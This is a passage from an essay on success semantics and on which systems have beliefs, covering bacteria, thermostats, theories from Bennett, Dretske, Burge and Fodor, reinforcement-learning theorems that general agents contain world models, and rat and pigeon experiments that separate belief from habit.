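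Swimming straight on is more useful than tumbling if and only if there is more food ahead. By Ramsey's recipe, the quiet state of the receptors is therefore a belief that there is more food ahead, and this belief can be false. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical all around some *Salmonella*, which swim in the same way. The bacteria stopped tumbling for a while, although no direction was better than any other. *E. coli* also swims towards a chemical that resembles aspartate but has no food value to it, much as Ramsey's chicken avoids a harmless caterpillar whose stripes resemble a poisonous one's.

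### Magnetic north or less oxygen

In 1986, the American philosopher Fred Dretske made another kind of bacterium famous, one that lives in water and contains chains of magnetic crystals. In the Northern Hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims down, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. A bar magnet held above the bacterium can lead it up into this water, which harms it. Dretske asked whether the bacterium has then misrepresented where the oxygen-poor water is, or correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

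Under Ramsey's recipe, if the bacterium has a belief, it is about oxygen, because swimming along the field is useful if and only if there is less oxygen that way. The magnet doesn't change this condition, so the belief is false when the magnet is there. This is a good result for the question of what the belief is about, but on this account the bacterium still has beliefs.

The biology complicates the example. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, the cells align with the field passively. The field turns the whole cell like a compass needle, which reduces a three-dimensional search to a search along one line. No state inside the cell has to combine with a desire to produce the turn, so Whyte's version of the theory does not apply to it. The direction a cell then swims along the line also depends on oxygen. The Woods Hole Oceanographic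 Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) says that northern bacteria swim north in the laboratory when oxygen levels are high, but describes a bacterium from New England that swims south instead. According to Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north*, this casts doubt on the standard theory of what the behaviour achieves. If biologists don't know what the swimming achieves, we don't know what condition makes it useful, so we can't work out its content.

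### Accepting the result

Daniel Dennett accepted that thermostats have beliefs of a very thin kind. We take what he called the intentional stance when we work out what a thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. In *True Believers* (1981), he held that a believer is just anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way. The computer scientist John McCarthy also defended attributing beliefs to thermostats.

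Dennett did not accept just any such description. Saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to, for example, doesn't help us predict anything. Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, makes a related complaint about a vending machine imagined by Ned Block. The machine sells a Coke for ten cents, so once someone has put in a nickel (five cents), it will sell one for another nickel. Block described its state at that point as a low-level version of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring in a nickel. Ramsey's recipe is less strict. Selling a Coke for one more nickel is useful if and only if someone has already paid the first, so the recipe would count the machine's state as a belief that someone has.

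Dennett thought that a thermostat's beliefs were hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could be connected to different parts and used to control the level of water in a tank. As we give it more kinds of sensor and more things to do, there are fewer things its states could be about, and he saw no particular point at which it starts to represent the world. Success semantics supports the same view of content, because more actions give us more success conditions to compare. But when we ask which systems have beliefs at all, his approach includes nearly everything, and we still need to explain what a hen has that a thermostat lacks.

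### No simpler description

Bennett thinks we can learn something by treating a thermostat as a believer, although he thinks it has no beliefs. Suppose it keeps a room close to 68 degrees. We can explain everything it does by saying that the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. An explanation that cites beliefs and desires covers exactly the same events, so it adds nothing.

He therefore proposes a unity condition. A system has beliefs and desires only if we can unify some of its behaviour by saying that it did what it thought would achieve a certain goal, but cannot cover the same behaviour with a single mechanistic rule. He calls a rule mechanistic if it links one sensory kind of input to one kind of movement, with at most a few adjustable quantities.

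Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that makes a certain call whenever a black patch covers at least 1% of a clear sky. A reflex would explain this. But suppose dozens of different sights, sounds and smells produce the same call, and all they have in common is that each is evidence of a predator. Bennett takes this as evidence that the animal thinks a predator is nearby, because we can't describe what the occasions share without mentioning one.

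Attributing beliefs picks out patterns that a physical explanation would miss, so it is more than a convenient way of talking. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) asks us to imagine a physiologist who can almost perfectly predict the movements of an animal facing a predator. She knows that it will go towards a tree and make climbing movements, but the small error in her prediction could leave open whether it will hold on. We may have no idea whether the animal will climb, swim or lie still, but still be able to predict that it will do something to improve its chances of escape.

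Thermostats and magnetic bacteria fail the unity condition. *E. coli* resembles one of Bennett's examples of a creature that fails it, an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. But *E. coli* has several types of receptor and swims towards several amino acids and sugars, so its inputs may not all be of one kind. Bennett classifies inputs by how they seem to the animal. If various signs that another creature is frightened reach the animal as one smell, they count as one kind.

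This makes the condition difficult to apply. All the receptors in *E. coli* affect the same protein, which carries the signal to the motors, so we could say the bacterium has only one kind of input. But the alarm-calling animal's dozens of cues must also come together inside it, at the latest in the nerves that produce the call. If that made them one kind of input, no creature would meet the condition. Bennett needs to say how far inside the creature we should look for a common factor. He allows for intermediate cases, in which talk of beliefs is "permissible but not very good", and *E. coli* may be one of them.

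A chameleon that catches flies would also fail Bennett's test for belief if a simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the direction of the tongue. The Pong policy could well fail for the same reason, because it needs little more than the ball's position and speed to work out where the paddle should go. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature shouldn't lose its beliefs just because it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that a creature with only one kind of movement can still have beliefs if many kinds of evidence can set off that movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he accepts that the creature has no beliefs.

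The unity condition does not follow from success semantics, because it is about what leads to an action, while success semantics is about what makes the action succeed. Bennett says it would be "magic" if the same smell led an animal sometimes to run, sometimes to climb and sometimes to dig, all in pursuit of one goal. He is right, since nothing would explain the difference. But if the animal has several goals, its desires can explain the difference. A squirrel that finds its nut by a single smell could dig when hungry and chase off rivals when full. It might well fail Bennett's condition, although it has the kind of state that Whyte's theory describes.

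### One state for many desires

Whyte's formula refers to any desire with which a belief might combine, but in *E. coli* it is hard to separate a belief from a desire. Its quiet receptors only make it tumble less, so we could equally well call their state a belief that there is more food ahead or an urge to keep going. Millikan calls states that describe the world and direct action at the same time "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The magnetic bacterium also has, at most, states of this kind.

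A thermostat does surprisingly well. Suppose the room is at 65 degrees. If the dial is at 75, the heating comes on, and if it is at 60, the heating stays off. The same reading therefore leads to different actions, depending on what we might call the thermostat's desire. We can now apply Whyte's formula, ignoring the small gap between the temperatures at which the switch opens and closes:

- For every setting s above 65, turning the heating on is right if and only if the room is below s.
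- For every setting s below 65, leaving it off is right if and only if the room is above s.

Only a temperature of 65 makes the action right at all of these settings. So Whyte's formula gives the reading more exact content than Ramsey's recipe did, because the same state serves many desires.

The obvious reply is that these desires are too similar, since they are all for temperatures and the thermostat can only turn the heating on or off. The farmer's desires for a safe dinner and for dead rats have much less in common. But an engineer could add variety by connecting one temperature reading to the heating, the windows and an alarm for frozen pipes. Success semantics gives a good reason to require variety, since variety separates a belief from an urge, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Some theorems address the related question of how much an agent with many goals must know about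 its environment.

Kim Sterelny sets a similar threshold in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). A cockroach that runs from a puff of air has what he calls a detection system, in which one cue produces one response. Enemies can exploit such a system by hiding or faking the cue, so an animal can benefit from tracking the same thing by several cues, as Bennett's alarm-caller does. Sterelny doesn't count this as anything like a belief if the animal can respond in only one way. A belief-like state must be decoupled, meaning that it tracks something without having the function of producing any specific behaviour. The animal can then use it wherever it turns out to be relevant.

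Sterelny's requirement therefore excludes the bacteria, an ordinary thermostat, and Bennett's alarm-caller if it can only call. Whyte's formula seems to require the same, if "any desire" includes desires that the creature has never had. But a number in a computer's memory is about as separate from any particular response as a state can be, since any program can read and use it. Few people would call a stored temperature a belief for that reason alone, and if the computer lacks something that belief requires, it is a desire of its own.

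### A state that got its job through learning

Dretske thought that thermostats and bacteria lack beliefs because of how their states came to control what they do. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an engineer connects a thermostat's coil to a furnace because the coil's shape indicates the temperature. What the coil indicates explains the engineer's design, but the thermostat had no part in making the connection. Natural selection similarly connected the magnetic bacterium's states to its movements over many generations. In an animal that learns, an internal state comes to control behaviour during the animal's own life because of what the state indicates. Dretske held that, because of this history, what the state means explains what the animal does.

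Ramsey's chicken meets this condition because it learned to avoid the caterpillars. *E. coli* does not, because its memory changes how active its receptors are but not the effect of that activity.

Millikan, by contrast, allows natural selection to give states their content, and Allen shows that this can extend content even to plants. When antelopes graze on African acacias, the trees produce more tannin, sometimes enough to kill the antelopes. They also release ethylene, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind respond to it by raising their own tannin within five to ten minutes. On Millikan's account, the ethylene represents the presence of grazing animals. Ramsey's recipe would make it easy to credit the downwind trees with a belief that antelopes are coming. Dretske's condition excludes the trees, but it also seems to rule out inborn beliefs in animals, even ones that serve many purposes.

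Whyte's formula for beliefs doesn't mention the agent's history. Allen reports that, on Millikan's account, if an exact copy of a person came into existence by accident, the copy would at first have no beliefs. If we could take the copy's desires for granted, Whyte's formula would give it the same beliefs as the original, because it would be disposed to act in the same ways.

But Whyte's account of basic desires involves learning, because it relies on reinforcement, and Chandler notes that Dretske offered a similar account. Finding aspartate doesn't make *E. coli* more likely to follow a trail of aspartate the next time, and a warm room doesn't reinforce anything in an ordinary thermostat. If we make reinforcement a requirement for having basic desires, neither has any, and without desires neither can have beliefs. This would answer the liberality objection from within success semantics,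 but it goes beyond Whyte, who used reinforcement to say what a desire is a desire for, not to decide which things have desires.

The learning requirement also wouldn't exclude every thermostat. Some learn a schedule from how their owners turn the dial. If an owner's correction makes the device less likely to choose the same setting the next day, the device has learned from its results, much as a program that learns Pong does. A defender of the requirement could accept this, but it would hardly satisfy people who object to attributing beliefs to thermostats.

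### Telling the world apart from its effects on the senses

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that perception, which on his view comes before belief, requires abilities called perceptual constancies. Because of these, a round plate looks round from the side, although its image on the retina is an ellipse, and a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. Constancies show that the creature separates how a thing is from how it affects the senses. Where there are none, he thinks, we can explain the behaviour by the effects on the senses alone, without saying that anything represents the world.

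The thermostat's coil responds only to its own temperature, so a lamp that warms the coil can make the thermostat respond as if the room were warm. *E. coli* also responds to the concentration at its own surface, although it adjusts to the background and responds to relative changes over a wide range of concentrations. Burge does not count bacteria as perceivers.

Requiring constancy adds a condition to success semantics, and Burge is suspicious of any attempt to derive accuracy from usefulness. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong that there is a fox, but it may live longer because it bolts. A defender of success semantics can reply that we should compare the rabbit's actions separately on each occasion. Bolting is better than grazing only when there is a fox, so most of the rabbit's beliefs that a fox is there are false, even though the habit is useful.

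Allen suggests a stricter requirement, that the creature can sometimes tell that its senses are misleading it. A thermostat can't tell whether the air or somebody's hand has tightened its coil. Vervet monkeys may be able to make a similar distinction. In one experiment, low-ranking males were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through glass than when she was behind a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. Afterwards, mothers who had seen the aggression attacked the males. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen treats this as an anecdote, but it suggests that the males could distinguish being unwatched from seeming to be unwatched. Success semantics explains how a belief can be false but doesn't require the believer to notice.

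### Crumpled shirts and paramecia

Fodor needed a threshold too, because critics said that his theory of mental representation could not exclude simple things. *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (Silvers, 1989) describes the worry as a slippery slope that ends with paper clips having mental representations. Fodor had replied to such critics in a 1986 paper about paramecia, single-celled creatures that in his example swim away from bright light.

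Campbell (1990) explains in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* that Fodor relied on a distinction between properties that figure in laws of nature and properties that don't. A law could connect the intensity of light to the movement of a paramecium. No law connects crumpled shirts to anything, because they come in too many materials, colours and shapes. Yet people see a crumpled shirt and iron it. According to Fodor, they detect properties that do figure in laws, such as patterns of light, and infer from these that they are looking at a crumpled shirt. This inference requires a mental representation. Thermostats and paramecia respond only to properties they can detect directly, so they don't need mental representations.

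Campbell asks how we could know which kind of property a creature is responding to. Perhaps paramecia recognise the sun, and mistake a lamp for it when they swim away from one. Fodor had no strict test, but he offered three signs that a creature is responding to something like a crumpled shirt:

- It says so.
- Many different patterns of stimulation produce the response, and none of them is necessary for it.
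- Other creatures that receive the same stimulation don't respond in the same way, because they know different things.

Creatures without language can't give the first sign, and paramecia don't give the others, since they respond to light from any source and, in Fodor's example, all respond alike. But Campbell argues that the test is circular, because we would have to know whether a creature has representations before we could tell what it is responding to. On Fodor's account, detectable properties cause the inference, so they seem to be enough to explain the behaviour. Silvers also thinks that counterexamples leave Fodor's distinction inconclusive. Image-recognition software poses a further difficulty, because it can pick out shirts in photographs fairly reliably. A defender of Fodor's threshold has to say either that the software represents shirts or that it only detects patterns that usually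 go with them, and it is hard to see why the second answer wouldn't apply to us too.

Success semantics can help answer Campbell's question about the sun. If bright light harms a paramecium whatever its source, swimming away from a lamp is useful, and the creature has made no mistake. We therefore have no reason to include the sun in the content of its state. We can't settle this with Fodor's threshold alone, because to apply it we must already know which property matters.

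### What success still decides

The thresholds of Bennett, Burge and Fodor all concern how a state comes to respond to the world, and none of them follows from success semantics. If we use one of them to decide which creatures have beliefs, success semantics is left with the role Dokic and Engel gave it, which is to determine what those beliefs are about. It is still useful in that role. We could use a rule about inputs to conclude that the magnetic bacterium is too simple to have beliefs, but not to decide whether a more complicated creature that also followed the field would have beliefs about magnetism or about oxygen.

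The success threshold also excludes some states that the other thresholds would admit. An animal might be able to judge the size of an approaching object at any distance, from many kinds of evidence, but use this only to decide when to blink. It would have constancy, and it may well meet Bennett's threshold. But if the state only ever leads to blinking, we can't say whether it is a belief that something large is coming or an urge to blink.

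## Proofs that success across many goals requires a model of the environment

Success semantics leaves open how varied an agent's goals must be before we can credit it with beliefs. But researchers in reinforcement learning have proved results about how much an agent's policy must contain about the environment if the agent succeeds at many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at long and varied tasks, we can work out from its choices alone roughly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that a policy might need to contain very little about the environment. Brooks thought that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and reacting, without representing anything.

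In these proofs, a "world model" is a set of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the term's meanings, and notes that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

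### What the theorem assumes

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can use everything that has happened so far, and it always gives the same action for the same input. It observes the full state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A farmyard where a fox can kill a hen doesn't meet the last condition, because no state in which the hen is alive can be reached after she dies.

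A simple goal is for something to be true now, at the next step, or eventually. We can combine simple goals in sequence (eventually get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step) or as alternatives. A robot with the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer, for example, would have to judge which was more likely to work. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

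For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

### How to recover a probability from choices

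Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with probability 0.7, and that it then swings shut. We offer the agent two tasks. It can step left and then push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at least k times. Or it can step right and push the door ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens fewer than k times. The chances of success are:

| k | Left: at least k openings | Right: fewer than k openings |
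|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

An agent that never chooses the worse task steps left when k is 7 and right when k is 8. Stepping left at 7 is the better choice only if the door's probability is at least about 0.65, and stepping right at 8 only if it is at most about 0.74, so the probability is near 0.7. We only need to see the first step for each value of k, so the agent never has to touch the door. If we repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome, we recover the whole model.

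An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 can take the worse task only if that task is at least 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse task is only 54% as likely at k = 7 and 62% as likely at k = 8, so this agent has to switch in the same place. If the failure rate is 0.5, the agent could choose the worse task at k = 7 or k = 8, and our estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Each push adds two simple goals (eventually be at the door and push it, then see it open or stay shut), and the first step adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that

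|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, with ten pushes and δ = 0, the error is at most about 0.14. With 1,000 pushes it is below 0.015. Even if δ is 0.9, meaning the agent need only be a tenth as likely to succeed as the best policy, 1,000 pushes bring the error below 0.05. The error stays small because, over 1,000 pushes, a slightly wrong estimate can lead an agent to choose a task with almost no chance of success. The guarantee is less useful for rare outcomes, since an error of 0.01 is small compared with a probability of 0.7 but ten times as large as a probability of 0.001.

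In the proof, a goal such as "at least 7 openings in 10" is in effect a bet on how often the door will open, and an agent that bets well on every door, at every threshold, obviously has information about doors. The theorem doesn't show that an agent good at ordinary tasks, such as fetching keys, has a model.

Richens and colleagues also tried their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, the agents were model-based, so they had learned transition probabilities and used them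 to plan, although the recovery procedure had no access to those probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model already known to be there, but leaves open whether model-free training produces one.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The theorem guarantees nothing for goals of depth 1, which concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a companion result about agents with only these goals. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy can't be used to infer limits on any individual transition probability.

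Suppose one door opens with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, and the agent wants to be through a door at the next step. It should push the first door, as it should if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. Its choice therefore shows only that the first door is at least as likely to open as the second. The agent can choose correctly from this ranking without learning the probabilities.

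The result depends on the goals being all-or-nothing. With the payoffs in Ramsey's example, a chicken that maximizes its expected payoff eats a caterpillar only if the probability of poison is below one in six. If the loss from being poisoned were 2 instead of 5, it would eat whenever the probability was below one in three. By varying this loss, we could work out the probability from the chicken's choices, although it never looks beyond the next mouthful. To recover a probability, we need choices that depend on how it compares with something we can adjust. We can set up that comparison with long goals or by varying the payoffs.

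### Replies and extensions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and whose failure rate is below one half. With a higher failure rate, an agent could choose between the two tasks by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would carry no information.

He also needed only much simpler goals. "At least 7 openings in 10" covers 176 sequences, but each of his goals has only two alternatives, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut once. With our door, the probability of staying shut once is 0.30, which is lower than the 0.34 for three openings in a row but higher than the 0.24 for four. The agent's choice therefore switches between three and four, which puts the door's probability of opening between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than we got from ten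 pushes.

Cifuentes's result about agents that can't fully see their environment is stranger. Even if every state looks the same, an agent that does well enough at these goals must have information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the agent can make its first choice and then wander at random, since there is no time limit and it will reach the door eventually. It may complete a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals were stated in terms of what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying probabilities, and Cifuentes thinks that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that the environment can be restarted so that we can test the agent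 repeatedly from the same history.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied model-free agents, which the original experiment left out. These agents store Q-values, which are estimates of future reward. Q-values for one goal may not be enough to recover a model of the environment. In a maze with a single exit, a Q-value shows how far from the exit a move will leave the agent, but not which square the move leads to if two are equally far away. Adding Q-values for other goals can distinguish the squares. Q-learning adjusts Q-values to fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues instead kept the trained agent's Q-values fixed and adjusted a candidate model until the two were consistent.

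In a grid of four rooms, an agent with one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when moves had fixed results. It took 4 goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In another experiment, an agent learned to move a simulated arm to four positions. New policies were then trained entirely inside the model recovered from that agent. Some of them had to reach particular speeds, which had never been a goal of the original agent, and they did nearly as well as possible. In a different task, an agent with goals about position and one with goals about speed yielded almost the same model.

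Compared with the original experiment, this is better evidence that training on ordinary goals can produce a model. But it requires access to the agent's Q-values as well as its choices. Where the Q-values don't determine a unique answer, the result may also depend partly on the candidate model used as a starting guess.

### Changes to the environment

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that an agent with one goal must have learned what causes what if it copes with changes in its surroundings.

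Suppose an agent has to judge from a patient's temperature whether the patient has a certain disease. The disease causes fever, but records of temperatures and diagnoses are equally consistent with fever causing the disease. The difference matters if every patient takes a drug that lowers fever, because a normal temperature is then much weaker evidence of health, and an agent that adapts correctly must treat it differently. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent gives a good policy for every change of this kind, which alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, and for every random mixture of such changes. By finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches, they can recover the causal structure among all the variables that affect the agent's payoff, along with the probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has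 small errors and may miss weak causal links.

The theorem holds for "almost all" decision tasks. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision can't affect its payoff by changing the environment. Diagnosis and image classification fit this restriction, but moving a paddle in Pong or digging for a nut does not.

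Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, an agent can plan for any goal involving temperature and disease without knowing which causes the other, as long as it knows how likely each action is to lead to each combination of the two. So giving a creature more goals may not be enough to show whether it has beliefs about causes, and we may have to change its surroundings.

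### The comparison with success semantics

The recovery procedure works much like Whyte's formula. Each of the agent's choices is right under a certain condition, and the procedure's estimate is whatever satisfies all of those conditions at once, as in the example of the thermostat and its dial.

A "right" choice has to mean taking the task with the better chance, as when we compared the chicken's two options. It can't mean completing the task, because even an agent with a perfect model of the door will fail to get 7 openings 35% of the time. We therefore lose Whyte's guarantee of success, but we can deal with degrees of belief directly. Dokic and Engel had to ask what an agent would do if it were certain, whereas the procedure finds a probability from the point where the agent's choices change.

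Success semantics and the theorem differ mainly in how they treat mistakes. Suppose the agent steps left at k = 5 and right at k = 6. These choices would be correct if the door opened about half the time, so success semantics lets us attribute to the agent the false belief that it does. With the real door, stepping right at k = 6 gives the agent a 15% chance of success when it could have had 85%. Its failure rate is at least 0.82, and the theorem then allows our estimate to be wrong by as much as 0.34. The theorem links the agent's choices to the real environment only by assuming that the agent rarely makes serious mistakes.

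Richens and colleagues describe a variant that allows for inaccurate models. If we assume that the agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But as they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the agent has a model, so the variant can show what the model contains but not whether it exists. Dokic and Engel made the same assumption. Richens and colleagues also warn against inferring a model merely because one fits the behaviour, since we could assign beliefs and desires even to a policy that moves at random.

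This warning also applies to Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim, from control theory, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this claim. It proves that if an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so any belief we attributed to it could never change. Used as a test for belief, the theorem would be at least as liberal as Ramsey's recipe.

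### From information to belief

An agent could pass the door test by storing a list of moves, with left for every k up to 7 and right for every k above 7. The procedure would recover 0.7 from this list, but nothing in the list stands for the door's probability. Whyte's formula requires a single state that combines with different desires, while the list has a separate entry for each goal. An agent couldn't store a list for every goal, because the number of possible goals grows far too quickly with depth. A network with limited memory would need a more compact representation, and a shared estimate of the door's probability is an obvious candidate. This makes an internal model plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that there is one.

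Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses its model, or what it knows. They argue, however, that a network's internal activity must encode the model, because that activity determines what the policy does. But this follows only for the activity across many goals taken together. While the network is pursuing one goal, its activity may need to encode only an action, such as "left". Similarly, the simulated arm's Q-values contained enough information to reach new speeds, but Letcher and colleagues had to extract the model and train new policies to use that information.

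The original theorem also doesn't cover the kind of belief we attributed to the squirrel, which has to keep track of a nut that is out of sight. The theorem is about what actions lead to, and it assumes that the agent can already see the current state. Cifuentes drops the assumption of full visibility, but he still recovers only transition probabilities, so his agent needn't have any idea where it is.

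Probably no real agent fully meets the assumptions. We couldn't give the test to the Pong policy, because it has only one goal. Real policies often fail after small changes, so a high score on the training goals isn't good evidence of a low failure rate on every other goal. The average failure rate is a more realistic measure. The procedure worked with it in an experiment in the 20-state environment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

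## Experiments that separate belief from habit in animals

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may press because it wants sugar and expects the lever to provide it, or because long practice has made pressing automatic. On an ordinary day we couldn't tell which. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to find out. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, they argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on:

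- a belief that the action causes a certain outcome
- a desire for that outcome

An experimenter can test whether an animal believes that an action causes an outcome by changing whether it does, and test whether the animal desires the outcome by changing how much the animal wants it. If the animal has both states and combines them rationally, either change should affect what it does.

Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, complained that people who credited animals with beliefs didn't adequately explain when it would be wrong to do so. One of her targets was the zoologist Donald Griffin, who discussed the larvae of caddis flies. A larva builds itself a case from rectangles of leaf in a staggered pattern. If someone cuts the front of the case off straight, the larva restores the pattern by clipping pieces of a different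 shape. Griffin thought this flexibility suggested intentional action. Heyes replied that such descriptions come to us too easily to be much evidence. In 1944, people who watched a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel attributed intentions to moving geometric shapes.

### Making the food unattractive

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested desire with a method now called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. Then, away from the lever, they injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after one of the two foods. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, and others the free food. When the rats had access to the lever again, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

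The experimenters withheld food in the last stage because rats that still got unpleasant pellets for pressing could have learned to stop from that punishment alone. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is nasty. A purely model-free learner can't do that, because it stores only how much reward pressing has brought in the past. The nausea can't explain the difference between the groups either, since both had been ill.

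In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained each rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When they made one food unattractive, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned it.

Pressing a lever is useful to a rat if and only if it produces food that is good for the rat. By Ramsey's recipe, a rat that presses therefore believes that pressing will produce good food. Whyte's theory lets us separate belief from desire. The rat that stops pressing still believes that the lever produces pellets, but no longer wants them.

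The effect can disappear with practice. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. When he made the food unattractive, the less practised rats pressed less, but the others kept pressing.

Ramsey's recipe gives the same content for both groups, because the same condition makes pressing useful after 100 presses and after 500. It therefore doesn't distinguish a belief from a habit. Whyte's formula does, because whatever drives the practised rat's pressing no longer combines with what the rat wants. That rat may still believe that the lever produces pellets, but the belief doesn't cause it to press.

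Long training doesn't always produce a habit. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation through long training if they had two actions that each earned a different food. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. The result with two foods fits the idea that a belief has to serve more than one desire. A rat choosing between two foods has more reason to keep track of what each action produces than a rat with one lever and one food, which can do well without keeping track.

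### Breaking the link between action and outcome

To test for the belief, experimenters keep the reward the same and change what the action does. Suppose a thirsty rat has a 5% chance of getting a drop of water in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. If it presses every other second, it gets about 1.5 drops a minute. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance of a drop in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. Water follows a press as often as before, but the rat now gets about 3 drops a minute however often it presses.

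This procedure is called contingency degradation. Lynn Hammond used it with thirsty rats in 1980, and they pressed much less. Pressing is useful if and only if

P(water | press) > P(water | no press)

by enough to be worth the effort. By Ramsey's recipe, then, the rat believes that pressing makes water more likely, which is a stronger claim than that water sometimes follows a press. Hammond's rats behaved as if the difference mattered to them.

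Free water could also reduce pressing by making rats less thirsty or by keeping them busy drinking. To address this, Dickinson and Mulatero trained rats in 1989 on two actions that earned different rewards, then gave them one of the rewards free. The rats cut back more on the action that earned that reward.

This is still weaker evidence of belief than devaluation, because the rats keep receiving rewards while they adjust. A model-free learner would also eventually stop pressing, once the stored value of doing nothing had risen to match the value of pressing.

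In an omission schedule, the action prevents the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal predicted food and pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. At first it pecked on every trial, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

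Birds can start pecking at a signal for food without first being rewarded for pecking. Experimenters force-fed some chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never approached or pecked at food. These chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it.

By Ramsey's recipe, the pigeon believes that pecking brings food, and it is wrong every time. Persistence alone would not rule out a belief, since people also hold on to false ones. But this case is odd because the pigeon starts pecking again when it has just received food for not pecking, and that evidence against the supposed belief should make it peck less. Even a model-free learner would do better, because it would learn a higher value for not pecking.

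### Chicks in the looking-glass

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice has to walk away from things to reach them. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 20 chicks that likewise had to walk away from food to reach it. The chicks had walked very little, because they lived in small cages that were lit for only five minutes an hour. At four days old, they learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley.

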